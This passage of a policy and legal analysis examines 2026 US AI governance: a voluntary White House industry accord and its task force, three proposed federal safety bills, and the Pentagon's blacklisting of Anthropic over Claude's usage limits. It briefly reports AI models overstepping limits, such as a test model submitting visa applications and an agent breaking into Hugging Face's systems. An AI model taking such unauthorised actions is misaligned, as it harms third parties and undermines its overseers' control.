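The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He sent round a draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to the accord, and Huang gathered support for it among the guests.

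*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed this to Politico and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment.

The officials' role in drafting the accord matters a great deal for judging it, but little is known about that role. They may have insisted on the outside auditor or removed a deadline. Critics could compare the second and third drafts of the European code of practice and see that discrimination had become an optional risk. Nobody outside the negotiations can do the same for the accord without its drafts.

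Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both had signed the European code a year earlier, so a general dislike of voluntary commitments is unlikely to be the reason. Without them, the agreement does not unite the industry as it was supposed to. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to".

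### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding" and that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). He also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord does not give them the powers they would need to do this. Google has no right under it to inspect OpenAI's controls, and no company can penalise another for skipping an audit.

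A company that broke the accord could still face legal trouble if it misled people about its compliance. If a developer advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could bring a deception case, and California could use SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that openly dropped its auditor would face much less legal risk, as Anthropic did when it announced the end of its promise to pause.

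The companies may still keep their promises, which no court would enforce, because they expect to need the government's goodwill. The government that sponsored the accord also controls their exports, buys AI products and has threatened Anthropic over its usage limits. But this pressure lasts only while officials care about the promises, and a company cannot know how much compliance will satisfy them.

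The executive order that Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and adds no safety duties. An order cannot change the wording of statutes, so Trump also asked Congress to adopt the new term, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

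On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would watch over the companies' work and that he would choose an overseer after consulting the industry. He then gave the job to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; and Scott Kupor.

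Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that meeting, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

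Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but cited no rule setting a deadline for either.

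The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the force met representatives of all six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
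| Announce a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance with the accord (an aim) | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then. A company whose directors first met in March would have missed the date without breaking its commitment.

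The companies still largely decide how strict these commitments will be. They write their own minimum standards, and the published commitments do not require those standards to match across companies. One developer could require a human to approve every action that an agent takes outside its test environment while another reviewed a sample once a week, and both would have minimum standards in place by the end of January.

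Each company also picks its own auditor. The accord calls for an "independent" one but, unlike the Illinois law, sets no conditions for independence. The six companies had four weeks from the meeting to find an auditor, although few auditors are qualified. They will have to hire these auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some companies and auditors may agree on the terms of an audit without knowing what standards it will use.

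The commitments set no deadline for completing an audit and do not stop a company from releasing models before the audit is complete. They also do not require a public summary, which Illinois will. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed, the company's directors would receive the report, but its customers might never hear of it.

### What power the government has over releases

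The accord gives officials no power to block a model. Their formal position comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Eastern Mirror quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

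The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury are to develop the test that determines which models count as advanced. The test is secret, and the NSA applies it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers in the programme may ask in advance whether a model they are building is likely to qualify as advanced. Only a select group of companies knows the details of the vetting itself, as Forlini (2026) reported in August.

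The administration has more power in practice than the order suggests. Earlier in the year, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In June it used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. The order's disclaimer does not rule out such actions, because it limits only what the order itself authorises, not officials' powers under other laws.

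*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill requiring pre-release approval as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. This slightly overstates the law, since no general licensing system exists and export controls were written for another purpose. But it fairly describes what a developer faces, because a company with a very capable model would be unwise to release it over the government's objection.

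This informal power makes the accord more useful to the state than its text suggests, because officials may be less helpful with a company's next release if it ignores its audit promise. A serious defect of this power is that nobody has published the conditions for approval. A company that officials hold back therefore cannot show that it has met them, nor can a citizen who thinks officials approved a dangerous model show that the conditions were not met. Officials could also trade leniency on safety for something else they want.

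### Public pressure or official approval for industry's rules

The accord produced some useful results. Six competitors, including two whose leaders had resisted a slowdown or a regulator, accepted outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Illinois will require them only from 2028, so even a loose audit in 2027 would come before the law requires one. The force also obtained dates that the companies had not put in their own text. Congress had passed no frontier safety law that would have produced any of this by January.

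The accord's origin suggests industry capture. Zuckerberg drafted it after twice arguing against stronger measures. In May, he, Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off an order on oversight of powerful models, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Other companies wanted different things, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Six weeks before the accord was signed, while officials were considering a draft order to create a regulator, Zuckerberg raised his concerns about the proposal with Trump. The accord he drafted made each company responsible for checking itself.

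The June order provides the best evidence of how a text changed. Earlier drafts had set 90 days of government access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), while the signed version encouraged 30. With 90 days, testers could have examined a model, asked the developer to fix a fault and tested it again. The cut followed the industry's intervention in May, which is consistent with companies having obtained it but does not prove that they did. By September, Constantin saw a wider pattern in which every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary.

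Whether this amounts to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense depends on what would have happened otherwise. The accord is much weaker than a federal regulator under the SEC would have been, but slightly stronger than no federal commitment. Trump may well have refused a regulator even without Zuckerberg's involvement. On the morning of the signing, he promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. If he meant it, the companies gave up a little in the accord and lost nothing by drafting it themselves.

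The accord would do the most damage if it served as a reason not to legislate. The signatories disagreed about that from the first day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, and Basu thought the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures.

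The narrow range of participants is another weakness. Published accounts of the December meeting mention officials and the six companies, but no consumer group, union, independent researcher or smaller developer. In the White House statement, officials and the companies also jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That week the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. Both may be right, because replacing encryption takes a long time and should start before the threat arrives. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that endorsed the reassurance, had made the disclosures that prompted the NSA's warning.

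In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups that were not party to the accord, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, asked for mandatory standards set by government and audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". They warned that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. The accord, signed thirteen days later, includes the audits but does not make them mandatory.

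The evidence favours a mixed verdict. The companies wrote the rules, while the state added prestige, deadlines and some implied pressure. This has probably improved safety slightly in the short run, but it has also given official approval to letting each company write its own standard. The force could shift the balance towards public influence before February by comparing the six sets of minimum standards, publishing them and objecting to the weakest.

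### Three bills that would replace persuasion with law

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would formally give the government the power over releases that it now exercises informally. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

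| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government | New Commerce Department regulator, which sets up the evaluations | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | Commerce Secretary | Government, by refusing the approval that every release of an advanced model would need | Government, if it finds a model dangerous |

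Hashim and colleagues, who strongly favour regulation, judge that the SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before public release. Testing before internal use matters because the recent break-ins happened during testing, before the models were on sale. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people, so a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation after an agent broke into its systems.

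Jacobs contrasted the bill with the current arrangement in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception". The outline combines civil penalties with emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, stressed that the bill provides an outside check on companies' work and leaves room for states such as Utah to act.

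The bill would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources it puts into building them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight too, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It could impose a limit on all developers at once, an assurance Anthropic lacked when it gave up its promise to pause.

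Government testing stops developers from choosing and paying their own examiners, but it creates other problems. CAISI would need to hire many more technical staff at government salaries, and evaluators who spend every day inside a company may come to share its view of which risks are reasonable. Wei and colleagues listed such relationships among the channels of industry influence. Rotating evaluators between companies would help.

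Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, but the government could still refuse approval if the evidence looked weak. The main danger is that a government with too few experts would approve whatever the verifier recommended, so that approval would reassure the public without adding scrutiny.

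The FRONTIER Act leaves the most discretion to the companies. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do and refers to "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If the revised bill has no federal standard for what is acceptable, developers and verifiers will have to decide, much as providers must under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. Officials could still block a dangerous model, but they would have to justify each decision without a published limit.

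The July version improved on the state laws in how it chose which companies to cover. Its upper tiers depend on what a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). California's stricter duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so a young laboratory that earned $100 million and spent several billion would not be subject to them.

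Companies will try to shape these laws as well. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous release. Anthropic had publicly asked for a government agency with the power to stop unsafe models, so its private draft shows why who wrote a bill deserves as much attention as what a company says it supports. Once the draft was public, critics could compare it line by line with Trahan's bill.

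None of the three bills would help soon. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. To become law, it would need the signature of a president who ruled out guardrails on the day he signed the accord, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

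## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic change its usage limits

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to let the military use its AI model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the government responded by banning the company from federal work. As in the Senate's dispute with FASB, public officials wanted a private body to change a rule it had written. But in Anthropic's case no industry had asked for the change, and the state itself stood to benefit.

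### The contract and the ultimatum

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, unlike a safety framework, which restricts the developer. A government that agrees to a usage policy therefore accepts limits set by a private company.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses. While those limits were in place, the department gave the company a top-secret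 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. If an agency had used Claude to compile profiles of millions of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

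Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. On 24 February, the same day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's demand. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and the department's partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

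Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. Michael wrote the risk assessment on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". According to PBS, Anthropic was the first American company known to have received the designation.

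### Who should decide on lawful military use

The department's main argument was about democratic accountability, since voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On this view, the law already determines what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions is governing soldiers without a mandate. If every supplier did the same, a commander might have to consult dozens of private policies before acting.

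Michael also raised practical objections. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and in 2025 a commercial version of the model had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because the department could not fully inspect how a model worked, it feared that a company with strong moral objections might secretly build them into a later version.

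This argument would be strong against a supplier that wanted to approve individual missions. Anthropic denied wanting that role and said its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The proposed telephone call gives the department's worry some basis, although the call would have been made to relax a limit. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

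The department also has some control over what counts as "lawful." Its own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows, and its main specific rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that it can rewrite.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, Amodei said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Second, he argued that AI surveillance threatened people's rights because surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. An analyst can study a few people's records, for example, but a model could combine the records of millions without any single step being illegal. Third, Anthropic claimed the freedom to choose its terms of sale. It pointed out that its contracts with the department had never included the two uses, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another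 supplier.

The reliability argument deserves weight because a developer knows much about how its model fails. But the department also tests each model, and the argument will weaken as models improve. The argument about rights belongs before Congress, since a gap in surveillance law remains open if only one company refuses to exploit it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

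Freedom to set terms is the easiest of the three to defend, because the defense depends only on the buyer being able to go elsewhere, not on Anthropic being right about weapons or surveillance. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

### Why this was not capture

The dispute does not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the state made the demand for its own use. Rival developers may have gained business from the ban, but there is no sign that any of them asked for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google.

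Treating the dispute as industry capture would also suggest the wrong remedies. Limits on lobbying or a better balance of interests on a committee would not have restrained a defence secretary seeking fewer restrictions on his own department.

The conflict of interest was inside the government, because Michael was negotiating the contract when he wrote the assessment that called Anthropic a security threat. The department's regulations required the undersecretary for intelligence, who had no stake in the negotiation, to write that assessment. Michael replied that his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but the department had not amended the regulations.

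That the pressure was not capture does not make it legitimate. The answer depends on which of the state's powers the officials were using.

### Buying, legislating and punishing

A government may decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. Judge Lin said the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and her orders never required it to use Claude. Buying decisions alone can change private rules, because a company that wants military work must now accept Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause. They can also make rules stricter, as Thomas proposed for developers' testing guidelines. A federal contract can override a promise in a developer's SB 53 framework.

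In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their speech, although judges must weigh the government's interests as a manager. When Judge Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Congress could instead legislate. It could authorise the military to use AI for certain kinds of surveillance, forbid it, or set reliability tests for autonomous weapons. Such a law would bind the department and every supplier, and members would have to vote for it in public. If it respected constitutional rights, it could override Anthropic's preferences more legitimately than a contract negotiator could. Hegseth threatened to use powers that Congress had already granted in the Defense Production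 Act, but he did not use them. Judge Lin found the threat hard to reconcile with the designation, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

What the government did went well beyond declining to buy. It took four measures:

| Measure | Effect | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation (California, August) |
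| Hegseth's order, 27 February | No military contractor could do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under Section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law | Excluded Anthropic from the department's "covered procurements" | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, September) |

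The order to contractors is the clearest case of punishment. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that made boots for the army from using Claude for its payroll. That would not have protected any military system, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it. Lawfare had similarly found that the order regulated private commerce far beyond what the procurement law allowed. TPAF (2026), a brief from a taxpayers' advocacy group, objected that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the contract.

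In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower policy. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, it said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But Hegseth had not withdrawn his post, and its threat had already frightened customers, even though officials had no power to carry it out. More than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

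### When persuasion becomes a threat

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the leading American case on informal pressure, the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had unconstitutionally censored paperback books, even though it had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone. The commission, set up to protect young people's morals, wrote to a distributor that it had found certain titles objectionable for readers under 18. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the books, and he withdrew them. He was legally free to ignore the letters, but few people would ignore a veiled threat of prosecution.

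The Supreme Court applied the principle to a regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo led New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she offered to go easy on unrelated breaches of insurance law by Lloyd's, an insurance market, if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, amounted to a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA, urge others to shun it and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement power to suppress the group's advocacy.

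Courts look at four things to distinguish persuasion from coercion, and none is decisive on its own:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory or other power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences for refusing

An official who tells a developer that its published safety report is alarmist is using persuasion, which becomes coercion if the official adds that an unrelated investigation will end once the company withdraws the report.

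Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was plainly a threat by these measures. He had power over the company's business, named the penalties and set a deadline. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect expression, and a demand for different contract terms is not necessarily an attempt to suppress speech. Buyers routinely refuse to do business unless a supplier changes its terms. It is difficult to tell whether officials punished Anthropic for its limits or for defending them in public.

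For that reason, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case mainly as a retaliation case. Judge Lin did not cite *Bantam Books*, and she cited *Vullo* only to reject the argument that a dispute about business practices cannot involve protected speech. Under the retaliation test, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had stayed silent.

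Officials' statements gave unusually direct evidence of motive. Michael stated in his assessment that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. A senior official had earlier promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", in a remark to Axios quoted by Scientific American. That remark is about the refusal, not the publicity, so it is better evidence of punishment than of retaliation for speech.

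The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the same limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and nobody had raised a supply-chain designation until the dispute became public.

Her reasoning protects a company that argues publicly for its own safety limits, because the argument is speech. A company that quietly refused the same demand and suffered the same penalties would have a much weaker First Amendment claim. It would have to rely on procurement law and on its right to a hearing before the government damages its reputation and bars it from contracts, and Anthropic won on both of those grounds too.

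### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, then ruled against all three on 27 August. The challenge to the Section 4713 designation went directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases during an armed conflict. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June.

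On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026), a Reuters report, states that the majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after its refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026).

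The courts disagreed most sharply about whether a supplier's openly stated limit can make it a security risk. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, and thought a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to spend months arguing about its contract. The D.C. Circuit majority, applying the other statute, left it to the defence secretary to balance the risks of a new technology.

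Katsas's concern is reasonable in general, because a model trained to be cautious might refuse a legitimate order at a critical moment, but it fits this dispute less well. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence in California that it could not shut down a deployed model, and the department stopped relying on that argument there. The department argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, but many other software suppliers could make such changes too. By the government's own account, the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. That is a poor reason to bar every military contractor from dealing with the company, though it may be a good reason to buy from someone else.

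The department could therefore legitimately make the demand and take its business elsewhere. The government-wide ban and the order to contractors were not legitimate, because they punished Anthropic for a refusal that the law allowed and, according to the California court's findings, for the speech that went with it. The Section 4713 designation is harder to judge because, although it is lawful under the September ruling, officials made it after announcing the outcome and relied on the word of the person negotiating the contract.

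On 13 October, two weeks after joining the White House accord, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, the latest status on record at the start of December 2026. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling. The government's earlier appeal of the March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

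Unless a higher court has changed either result, civilian agencies and contractors may deal with Anthropic, but the department may exclude it from the procurements that Section 4713 covers. If the September ruling stands, other developers will have to consider that they could lose more than the contract by refusing a military customer's terms.

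## Criteria for legitimate public involvement, tested on the cases

Nobody in industry asked Pentagon officials to punish Anthropic, so checking only for capture would miss what was wrong in that case. The Senate was entitled to vote as it did on stock options in 1994, but the companies that stood to gain had sought the vote, which a check of legal power alone would miss. Catching both problems requires all five questions: authority, origin, process, content and remedy.

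### Existing criteria for private rule-making

The most widely used criteria for international standards come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose committee on technical barriers to trade adopted them on 13 November 2000. Weiss (2016) lists the six principles: openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and the development dimension, which concerns the obstacles poorer countries face in taking part. Under the decision, whether a standard counts as international depends on how a body developed it, not on the body's name. ISO and IEC have published recommended practices to help their national members apply the principles.

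Most of the six principles concern process. They cover who may join, whether outsiders see drafts in time to comment, and whether the procedure favours particular suppliers or countries. The relevance and effectiveness principle partly concerns content, but the WTO worries mainly about standards that keep out foreign products, not ones that protect people too little. The principles also bind only the standards body, not a government pressing it from outside, so they would not have protected FASB from the Senate.

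*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises research by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli on ISO, IEC and the international accounting board. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews, and found that private rule-making is highly political, although participants conduct the politics "in technical language". Groups that learn of a project early and present a united position tend to win, so a committee open to everyone can still favour the well organised.

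The legal scholar Harm Schepel looked for safeguards in procedure. According to Verbruggen (2019), in *Good governance of private standardization and the role of tort law*, he identified three pillars of the rules that standards bodies have adopted: meaningful involvement of interested parties, access to drafts, and deliberation led by experts. *Law and Constitutionalism in the Mirror of Non-Governmental Standards* (Meidinger, 2004), a comment on Schepel's work, argues that private standard-setting increasingly uses the procedures of public law.

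*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) calls for any AI governance structure to be at least representative, transparent and accountable. The WTO principles lack accountability, which requires decision-makers to answer to somebody afterwards. But neither list directly addresses who wanted a particular change, or whether a public body had the power to press for it.

### Why each question is needed

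The Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude and its order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic differ mainly in authority. The same officials took both steps to get the same change, and Anthropic could challenge both in court, so the other four questions have nearly the same answers for each. But the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and no statute authorised the order to contractors. The question of authority also covers officials who use a real power for the wrong purpose, as the NRA alleged New York's insurance regulator did.

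Without the question of origin, the Senate's vote on stock options would look like ordinary democratic oversight. The companies affected had campaigned for the vote, which is a reason to examine the senators' stated concern for jobs more closely and to find out who argued the other side. The campaign does not prove the senators wrong, since companies sometimes ask for good rules.

Process matters most in judging the October 2025 decision by CEN and CENELEC to speed up the European AI standards. Their technical boards could change their own procedures, and there is no public evidence that a company asked them to. The decision set no requirement for AI systems and preserved member states' right to object after citation, but it gave consumer groups and unions less chance to correct a draft before the first edition. Process also affects how well anyone can answer the other questions. Without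 minutes of the provider workshops on the European code of practice, outsiders cannot tell whose arguments persuaded the drafters.

An intervention can be lawful and open and still leave people less protected, as the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI did. This loss is visible only if the criteria cover what an intervention changes. It may still be justified, but the public body should have to explain what people get in return.

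A public body that never looks at the technical content of a standard will miss the decisions about risk that a committee makes there. Some supporters of European standardisation thought public bodies could mostly leave this content alone. They believed harmonised standards separated legal matters, for public authorities, from technical ones, for manufacturers. Joerges (2004), in *The Turn to Transnational Governance and its Legitimacy Problems*, took this description from Schepel and dismissed it as "Neither a wonderful, nor a real world".

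The state laws on safety frameworks show why remedy needs its own question. They do well on the other four questions, but only an attorney general can enforce them. If the attorney general accepts a vague framework, a good rule can fail in practice, and the people it should protect cannot correct the failure.

Ordinary liability law does little to fill this gap. Verbruggen examined American cases in which people sued standards bodies over inadequate product standards. In most, the court held that the body owed the injured person no duty of care, often because the two had no specific relationship. Europe has almost no case law on the subject. Schepel had thought it should not be hard to develop a duty of care that would "punish the pursuit of narrow private interests". He also saw room for EU courts to review harmonised standards directly, but Cuccuru, in *European Judiciary and Harmonised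 Standards*, argues that the scope for meaningful review is very limited.

### The evidence needed to allege capture

Carpenter and Moss compare a weak allegation of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son. The argument gives detectives a reason to look at the son, but no jury should convict him on it. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

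1. Set out a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that other people could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with the intent of causing the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The evidence for each part comes from different records. The best starting point for defining the public interest is a text that predates the dispute, such as a statute, its recitals or the European Commission's request for a standard. Otherwise, an accuser can define the public interest as whatever the industry opposed.

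Successive drafts, such as those of the European code, are the best evidence of a shift. Recorded votes show who supported a change, and marked-up copies of a safety framework show which promises a company weakened. But officials may stop enforcing a rule without changing its text, so inspection and penalty records matter too.

Meeting logs, lobbying papers and emails are evidence of what the industry did. Dated records are the most useful, because a request made after a change cannot have caused it. Anyone alleging capture also needs some evidence that the drafters received the request and acted on it. The drafters' published reasons would help, as would a list of company requests they refused.

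An attendance list proves none of the three. It shows that a company had an opportunity to influence the text, not what its employee said, whether anyone agreed, or whether the public lost anything. Companies had many seats on Europe's AI standards committee, yet the committee wrote its own standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which large technology companies reportedly wanted. Nor does a company's absence prove that it had no influence, because it can work through a legislature, a foreign committee, or the people who appoint the rule-makers.

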